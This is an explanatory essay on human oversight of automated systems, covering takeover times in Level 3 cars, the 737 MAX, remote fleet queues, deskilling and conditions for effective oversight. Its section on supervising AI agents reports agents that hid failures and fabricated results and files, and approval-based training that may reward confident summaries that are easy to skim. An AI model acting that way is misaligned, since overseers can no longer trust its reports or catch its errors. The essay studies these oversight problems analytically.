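The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants changed their identification 65.1 per cent of the time when the "robot" was a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Confidence mattered more. People who kept their answers had been surer of them from the start.

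The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and in principle they could have worked out that it was guessing. If one partner is right with probability a, the other with probability r, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r of trials. If that rate is one half, at least one of them must be guessing. But 12 trials are too few to estimate the rate well, and nobody told the participants how accurate they were, so it was not obviously foolish to defer to a partner who might be better at the task.

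These results differ from the West Point ones partly because Holbrook and colleagues' figures cover only trials in which the robot disagreed. The tasks also differed. The cadets could compare what they had seen with a guide to the aircraft's features, whereas the drone participants had only a fading memory. This suggests that people are better at resisting a machine that is wrong when they have something else to check it against.

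How much people trust a machine's advice may also depend on its subject. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often said they distrusted a robot's moral advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these were self-reports, and people who defer to a machine may not realise or admit it.

None of these experiments measured the error rate of trained weapon operators. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Trained operators would know the job better, which should help them resist wrong advice, but they might also have seen the machine give good advice for months, which should make resisting harder. Experiments in which volunteers spend a few minutes with an adviser that is wrong half the time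 can't show which effect is stronger. They do show that people who have the final say, and who know they are meant to be protecting civilians, can still give way to random advice from a machine.

The experiments also provide little evidence about silent failures. In the trials with advice, participants saw the machine's answer after giving their own, so they could easily see any disagreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission. An operator whose weapon has begun to misidentify aircraft without warning may have no second answer to compare with the weapon's.

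### When the instruments are wrong

Even an attentive and suspicious person can miss a failure if the instruments don't show it. In 1979, an indicator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made an open valve appear closed. Watching the indicator more closely would only have made the staff more confident that the valve was closed.

An indicator can mislead operators if it shows the command that a controller has sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position. To catch the error, an operator needs an independent reading, such as the temperature or flow in the pipe beyond the valve. The operator also needs a reason to believe that reading when the two conflict, because people who have relied on an indicator for years may well decide that the other instrument is broken.

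The absence of a warning can also mislead people. When the stall warning stopped on flight 447, a pilot could easily have concluded that the aircraft was recovering.

### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents face several of these problems at once. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps. It might search files and write and run code, sometimes stopping to ask for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents are badly designed for the people who have to oversee them. The overseer is often the user, who is trying to do other work at the same time.

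Frequent requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Even users who want to check can't keep up, because the agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. So they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

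The agent's account of its work may also be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task did not report the failure and instead produced unsupported results, substituted other sources or fabricated files. This resembles the faulty valve indication at Three Mile Island, but it is harder to guard against because an engineer can find and correct the fault in an indicator, while an agent's report can be wrong in a different way each time. The report may also be so well written that nobody thinks to check it.

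Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired user might approve a confident summary without reading the details. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making mistakes even harder for the next user to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible loop and have not measured it.

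They claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on automation lose the skill and judgment they need to supervise it. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to new machines. Some of the evidence is still thin, because it comes from users' own reports or from people who used AI to write essays, which is a different job from supervising an agent. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents better than they do now.

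### What helps

Telling Mackworth's volunteers to pay attention did not help them, but giving them breaks did. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which people watched for double steps on a clock and also responded to flashes of light. Those who worked without a pause detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both problems.

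Shorter watches should help for the same reason, but they mean more handovers, and someone who has just taken over may not yet know how the system normally behaves. When the decline begins within minutes, as it did in the test with the images, no practical shift is short enough. Brief pauses may then help more than changing staff, provided that someone or something else can keep watch during them.

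Better alarms can alert operators to failures they would otherwise miss, so that nobody has to watch a screen constantly. But when a fault is rare, a sensitive alarm will mostly be wrong. Suppose an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults and goes off by mistake in 1 per cent of checks. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, only about one alarm in 100 will be genuine. An operator who hears that many false alarms will soon stop reacting. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two independent sensors to agree, but the system will then miss faults that only one sensor detects.

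A useful alarm must also show people exactly what is wrong and where, unlike the vague message at Notre-Dame. Even a very good alarm can fail, which raises Bainbridge's question of who will notice when it does.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer misses one, the employer can order a break, a change of task or more training. They did not test this, but earlier research gives some reasons to expect it to work. Planted errors make errors less rare, and Baddeley and Colquhoun's participants found a larger share of the targets when targets were more common. Planted errors also allow feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers. And they stop the machine from appearing perfect, which should reduce the excessive trust that Lyell and Coiera described.

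Planting faults has drawbacks. Baddeley and Colquhoun's participants also raised more false alarms when targets were common. Operators may learn to recognise the planted faults, or mistake a real fault for a test and wait for someone to tell them it is one. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. The planted faults also have to be realistic, because an operator who catches every obvious one may still miss a subtle real fault.

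Designers can also ask people to commit to their own judgment before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop the machine's answer from anchoring the person's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, and they cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants gave an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Committing first probably works best for people who can go back and check the evidence.

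## Taking over in time

An operator who notices a fault still has to deal with it before it does any harm. The time available is the time budget, which runs from the first sign of failure to the last moment at which action still prevents harm. A takeover, the passage of control from the machine to the person, succeeds only if everything that has to happen fits into that period:

waiting + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the machine's response ≤ time budget

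A takeover may start late because the alarm is delayed or the person is busy with another machine. The person then has to notice the problem, work out what is happening, choose what to do and do it. The machine also needs time to respond. A car at motorway speed, for example, takes several seconds to stop even if the driver brakes hard. Some steps can overlap, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while looking up at the road, so adding up the time for each step gives a cautious estimate of the total.

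Most people respond fairly quickly and a few respond very slowly, so the average is a poor guide to how much time to allow. Suppose that half of all drivers finish every step within four seconds, and that their times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve stretched to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then about 4.5 seconds. Allowing 4.5 seconds would be too short for two drivers in five, seven seconds would be too short for 13 per cent, and ten seconds would be too short for 3 per cent.

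### The fallback-ready user

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, is published by the engineering body SAE International and sets out the levels of driving automation that carmakers commonly use. It defines each level by what the user and the system are each supposed to do in ordinary driving and when something goes wrong. At Level 2, the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may do something else but must remain a "fallback-ready user".

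Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry that reproduces the SAE definition, describes a fallback-ready user as someone who is qualified and able to drive, and who is "receptive" both to the car's requests to intervene and to evident failures in the vehicle. Being receptive demands much less than keeping watch, because the user has to respond to an alarm or to something as obvious as a burst tyre, but doesn't have to spot a pedestrian whom the software has misjudged. This removes most of the difficulty of noticing a problem, provided that the car recognises when it has reached its limits. Levels 4 and 5 do not assume that a fallback-ready user is available.

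Connected Automated Driving's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025) describes a car driving itself in congested motorway traffic. Emergency workers are directing all traffic off at the next exit because of a crash, so the car asks the user to intervene. The user becomes the driver and steers the car off the motorway. This case is forgiving because the traffic is slow and the car could stop if nobody responded.

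Some Level 3 cars can reach a safe state without help, for instance when there is a clear hard shoulder beside them. But according to Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback*, a Level 3 system can't guarantee this in every situation it is meant to handle. The person is there to take over in the remaining situations, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

SAE expects the user to respond "in a timely manner", but its definition doesn't set a number of seconds. The engineer Thomas Sheridan criticises the definition in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. He derives an optimal design for the request to intervene and argues that a car with such a design should never simply be called "conditional driving automation", SAE's name for Level 3. The label matters less than the engineering question of what the car should do if the person doesn't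 respond.

### Ten seconds at 130 kilometres an hour

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

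When the car needs the driver, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The sequence is as follows:

1. The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and it suspends whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. It carries on driving.
2. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
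3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", its own attempt to stop safely. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request, except in a severe failure, when it may begin at once.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
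5. Once the car has stopped, it must not move off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence, including while the car is slowing down.

At 130 km/h a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. A car that keeps its speed until the manoeuvre begins therefore stops about 19 seconds and 524 metres after the request. For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before it gets there.

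An unexpected event may leave much less time. If the sensors detect a stationary vehicle 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in five and a half seconds. It can brake to a halt in that distance, but it can't give the driver ten seconds' notice first. The regulation therefore requires the car to avoid the collision itself. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from its maximum operating speed, and when a collision is imminent it must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver. This follows Bainbridge's advice that the response must be automatic when a failure unfolds in seconds.

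The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also warn the driver if it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. It could therefore travel for 45 seconds, or 1.6 kilometres, between the driver's last sign of wakefulness and the request.

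The car waits at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, but the driver may spend less time than that preparing. A driver who takes hold of the wheel after two seconds can end the automation immediately if the car confirms that they are attentive. Looking mainly at the road ahead is enough to count as attentive, and the car cannot check whether the driver understands what is happening on the road.

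Taking over in time is even harder after a severe failure, because the driver may get less warning than in other cases, when the car is also less able to help. The regulation allows for the car being unable to meet its other requirements in this situation, and requires only that it aim to transfer control safely to the driver.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Most research on takeovers measures how soon drivers start to act. Studies often count a driver as having started once they turn the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or press the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down, which they can do without knowing what is in the next lane.

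The German insurers' accident research group separated these things in a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* gives the results for people who had been heavily distracted while the car drove itself:

| What the drivers did | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road again | 3–4 seconds |
| Put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
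| Switched off the automation | 7–8 seconds |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

The first three figures are the times by which 90 per cent of drivers had done these things. Many must have driven for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going. A glance in the mirror is only a rough sign of understanding. People who had been driving by hand also took some time to look, but the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer.

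*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest set of figures, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times from different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how urgently people had to act. In one experiment, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so. Someone with plenty of time may sensibly adjust the seat and check the mirrors first, so a long takeover time does not always mean the driver was unable to take over sooner.

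Pooled comparisons within experiments suggest what designers and drivers could change. Holding a device, such as a phone, added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. Having their eyes closed beforehand slowed drivers by 1.19 seconds, although only a few studies tested this. Adding a sound or vibration to a purely visual request cut about 1.4 seconds, also based on few studies. People were a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the experiments tested the same participants repeatedly, so their average times are probably shorter than those of a driver who faces a real takeover request for the first time in months.

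The averages also leave out the people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues note that collision risk depends on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget based on averages. Response times also tended to vary more in conditions with longer averages, so the slowest drivers may be even further behind the average when a takeover is demanding.

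Claims Journal (2017) reports an experiment in which Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 miles an hour in normal traffic, with nothing dangerous ahead. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower if they had been doing something else. The slowest driver might have reacted sooner in an emergency, but in this test a car that began to stop ten seconds after the request would have started braking before that driver took the wheel.

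Takeovers in real cars look faster. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars.

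*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may cause some of this, but urgent situations are also more likely to end in a crash however the driver responds. The two meta-analyses disagree on some points. Zhang and colleagues found that other traffic slowed takeovers and urgency sped them up, while the later review found the opposite for both. These disagreements suggest that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up and classified the situations.

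Driving may remain worse for a while after the driver takes over. Simulator studies have found delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, and longer periods seem to worsen these effects. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested for them in 17 drivers on a test track because nobody knew how far the simulator findings applied to real driving.

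Liang and colleagues propose that designers set the time budget by adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre, and it allows for errors in the prediction. They calculated an average buffer of 6 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from earlier studies, which had recommended budgets of 7 to 15 seconds. Most of the budget would therefore come after the driver first moves the controls. The 6-second figure is a rough guide at best, because the studies used different criteria for a sufficient budget and several recommended a minimum instead of an exact figure.

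Liang and colleagues think performance improves as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, then worsens if the budget becomes far too long. A driver who sees nothing wrong for half a minute after an alarm may treat it as false. The researchers would prefer a budget that adapts to the driver and the traffic, but the car would then have to predict how long a particular person will take, and an error could leave that person with too little time.

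Ten seconds thus seems enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but it may be too short for many distracted drivers to understand the traffic. The automatic stop protects drivers who respond late, but it does less for a driver who responds early, switches off the automation and then changes lanes without looking.

### The response Boeing expected from pilots

Carmakers can test takeovers with ordinary drivers before selling a car. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on assumptions about how pilots would respond, and its supporting tests omitted many of the conditions pilots would face.

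The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The original version used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a fault in that sensor could activate it. A full activation lasted just over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

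Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, pull back on the column and correct the trim at once. If the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim motor. The assessment allowed about four seconds for the initial response. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

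On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, a faulty sensor also set off other warnings. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the crew were warned that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The aircraft then dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

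In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause the movement or the alarms that would come with it. The tests therefore measured how pilots handled one clear problem, whereas the accident crews first had to work out which of several problems was the important one.

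The failure was survivable. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit. They eventually switched off the trim motor and landed. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019 and killed 157 people, the crew also switched off the motor, as Boeing expected crews to do. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

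Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. The problem therefore went beyond Boeing.

The US board asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, to make manufacturers consider how all the alerts a failure might trigger would affect the pilots' response. It also wanted better methods, developed with human factors experts, for testing assumptions about how pilots respond. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that reformed certification and required new large aircraft to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to deal with first. Congress later exempted the last two versions of the 737 MAX, on condition that Boeing added other safety improvements.

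Boeing also changed MCAS before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. The software now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't counter it with the column. Pilots now have to train for the failure in a simulator. The software changes may well be more dependable than the training, because they give the crew more time even if nobody responds as expected.

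### One person for many machines

The pilots of a 737 MAX had only one aircraft to look after, but a remote operator may have dozens of vehicles. A vehicle that needs help may have to wait until the operator has finished with another one.

Queueing theory gives a simple way to estimate the wait. Suppose one operator looks after 40 driverless vehicles. Each asks for help 0.5 times an hour on average, at random moments, and the operator needs 1.5 minutes on average to deal with a request. Handling times vary at random too, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. Let λ be the number of requests an hour and μ the number the operator could handle in an hour of continuous work. Then:

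- share of time the operator is busy: ρ = λ/μ
- average wait before the operator starts on a request: ρ/(μ − λ)

Here λ is 20 and μ is 40. The operator is busy half the time, and the average wait is 0.5/20 of an hour, or 1.5 minutes. Small increases in demand have a large effect once the operator is nearly always busy:

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
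| 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 1.0 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The last row describes the mathematical model, which assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the queue is. In a real fleet, a vehicle waiting for help sends no further requests, so the queue can't exceed 40 vehicles, at which point the whole fleet has stopped.

Even an operator who is idle half the time can't reliably provide quick help. The chance of waiting longer than a time t is ρe^(−(μ − λ)t). At 0.5 requests per vehicle per hour, 47 per cent of requests wait more than ten seconds and 9 per cent wait more than five minutes. These figures don't include the time the operator then needs to understand the scene. A remote operator shared among 40 vehicles therefore can't do what UN Regulation 157 requires of a driver, so the vehicles must be able to reach a safe state and wait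 there.

Sharing a queue among several operators shortens waits, because they are unlikely to all be handling long requests at the same time. Ten operators who share 400 vehicles that each make 0.9 requests an hour are as busy as the single operator in the second row, but the average wait drops from 13.5 minutes to about one.

This only works if the vehicles get into trouble independently. If all 40 vehicles ask for help at once, one operator who spends 1.5 minutes on each needs an hour to answer them all, and the average wait is about 29 minutes. Ten operators with 400 simultaneous requests are no better off, because each still has 40 to answer.

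On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. The cars remained in control of the driving while the remote workers responded to the requests.

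The queueing model explains why a system that normally copes can fail so abruptly, but it assumes that requests are random and independent, which they were not during the power cut. Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, so the model's numbers can't be properly tested against the incident. The power cut also showed that stopping is not always safe, since a car that stops in the middle of a junction protects its passengers but may delay a fire engine.

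Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Reducing requests in this way is probably more effective than hiring staff for a rare peak, but it means the cars will more often proceed without human confirmation in the conditions that had triggered those requests.

Research on drones suggests that the simple model is too optimistic even without a power cut. A formula from robotics estimates how many vehicles one person can control as NT/IT + 1, where NT (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can manage without attention and IT (interaction time) is how long the person spends on it. If each vehicle makes a request every two hours and each request takes 1.5 minutes, the formula gives 81 vehicles, close to the queueing model's limit of 80.

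*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) included the time that vehicles lose while waiting in its estimate of how many one person could control. Vehicles wait in queues and while the operator gets used to a different vehicle's situation. The main cause of delay, though, was the operator not realising that a vehicle needed help. In a simulation of several drones, including these waits reduced the estimate by up to 67 per cent. It fell by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only had to deal with exceptions.

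Those percentages come from one simulation and don't transfer directly to taxis, but the same effect appears in the example of the 40 vehicles. If the operator needs an extra 1.5 minutes to understand each new scene, the handling time doubles to three minutes. At 0.5 requests per vehicle per hour, the operator who seemed to be idle half the time is now busy all the time, and the queue never clears.

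## The skill, authority and controls needed to intervene

A remote operator who responds to a stranded vehicle in time must still know how to move it, have permission to do so and have controls that work. Any human fallback needs the same skill, authority and controls, and automation tends to erode the skill.

### How skill fades

One of Bainbridge's ironies is that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the failures, which demand more than routine skill. The copilots of Air France flight 447 had to fly by hand in turbulence at high altitude, which their training had not covered. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the cockpit also had no direct display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, which determines whether an aircraft stalls.

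Nobody had taught the copilots to fly by hand at that height. An airline that expects the autopilot to do all the flying in cruise has little reason to teach this skill. Automation can therefore stop people from gaining a skill as well as cause them to lose one.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues examined which skills airline pilots lose. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying was automated. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did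 worse on these mental tasks. Casner told Inside Science that the pilots had "pretty good awareness of problems" but were not so good at troubleshooting them.

Similarly, the crew of flight 447 noticed within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, but BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists their failure to connect this with the right procedure among the causes of the accident. Their hand-flying was also poor, which fits Casner's results less well, but his pilots faced fairly simple instrument failures in a simulator, while the crew of flight 447 were in a storm over the Atlantic at night.

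Casner's team recommended extra practice in flight or in a simulator, but they had not tested pilots before and after such practice, so their study doesn't show how much skill it restores. Practice probably helps most with the skills people rehearse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at spotting those errors later. Pilots who once learned to fly by hand may gain more from an hour of diagnosing faults in the simulator than from an hour of flying smooth approaches.

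### Doctors working without their AI

Medicine provides a more direct measure of how people perform when they have to work without automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after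 the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found growths in about 39 more of the later patients. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The average number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

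Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors may have stopped searching as hard for adenomas rather than forgotten how to recognise them. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average and probably didn't lose that skill in three months.

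There are other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Including those with AI, the clinics carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap, and thinks the adjustments may not have removed every difference between the two groups of patients. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by whether patients were over or under 60.

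Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than they had managed without AI before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But the figure would also make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time for each patient.

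A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp (growth) that the doctor judged to be 5 millimetres or larger, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

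| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Poland, 19 experienced doctors | Norway, 6 experienced doctors | Norway, 7 less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

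Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the harm may disappear some time after people stop using the software. That would do little to help a human fallback, who usually relies on the machine until it fails and, unlike the Polish doctors, may not know when it has stopped working.

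The evidence of deskilling in medicine is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Scientific American that deskilling has no established solution yet.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A skilled person can still be a poor safeguard if they lack the power or the will to act. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person who oversees an automated system is effective if and only if they have:

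- causal power, meaning that they can change what the system does or what effects it has;
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see when to act and what would help;
- self-control, meaning that they can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

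Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet the other conditions, rather than as a separate condition. For example, a pilot who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault does not meet the condition of epistemic access.

A factory worker who supervises a robot might have a stop button that halts the whole production line and a manager who punished the last person to press it needlessly.

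A worker supervising a robot has causal power over it if her stop button works. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for an action that seems to influence the system but makes no real difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. Pressing a working button would also become a pseudo-option if her manager restarted the robot every time without checking it. The threat of punishment for pressing the button wouldn't by itself make it a pseudo-option, because she could still stop the robot, even if the threat made her reluctant to do so.

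A worker may know enough about a robot to recognise danger, but if she expects to have to justify stopping it, fear can make her wait for more evidence than she needs. The robot may injure someone before she gets it. Having no real choice may also affect how well informed people feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. These were the participants' own perceptions, so they don't show that people without a choice actually knew less.

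Fear of a reprimand doesn't normally take away an operator's self-control, since she can still decide to press the button and do it. She would lack self-control if she were too exhausted to pay attention, or if the job were so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Panic could have the same effect.

Her intentions are the main problem, because she wants to keep her job as well as prevent injuries. Sterz and colleagues give the similar example of people who have to file a report whenever they override a system. They may leave a bad output alone if they think they could not explain an override well.

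A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability that the robot is about to injure someone, H the harm if it does, and F the cost of a needless stop. The expected harm of carrying on is pH, and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)F. Stopping is therefore the better choice when:

p > F/(F + H)

If an injury is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should press the stop button as soon as the probability of an injury exceeds 1 per cent. But if being blamed for an injury would be only three times as bad for her as being punished for a needless stop, and she thinks only of herself, she will wait until the probability exceeds 25 per cent.

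Her employer could bring the two thresholds closer together by promising not to punish anyone who stops the robot in good faith. Ending requests for explanations altogether might be a mistake, because Sterz and colleagues think people who feel accountable may also pay closer attention. Her manager could ask about failures to stop as well as needless stops, so that doing nothing is no longer the safer choice for her.

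People also need a job they can do properly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities and a chance to contribute something meaningful. Employers can't expect people to stay motivated for long if their checking task is impossible.

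Sterz and colleagues reached their four conditions by argument rather than experiment. They deliberately left open how much power or knowledge is enough, because this differs between systems. Their list is therefore more useful for identifying what an operator lacks than for deciding whether that operator is good enough.

### When stopping is safe

A worker beside a robot can decide fairly easily whether to stop it, because a stopped robot is nearly always harmless. An exception is a robot that has trapped someone against a wall. Cutting the power may leave the arm where it is, so workers nearby also need a way to move it.

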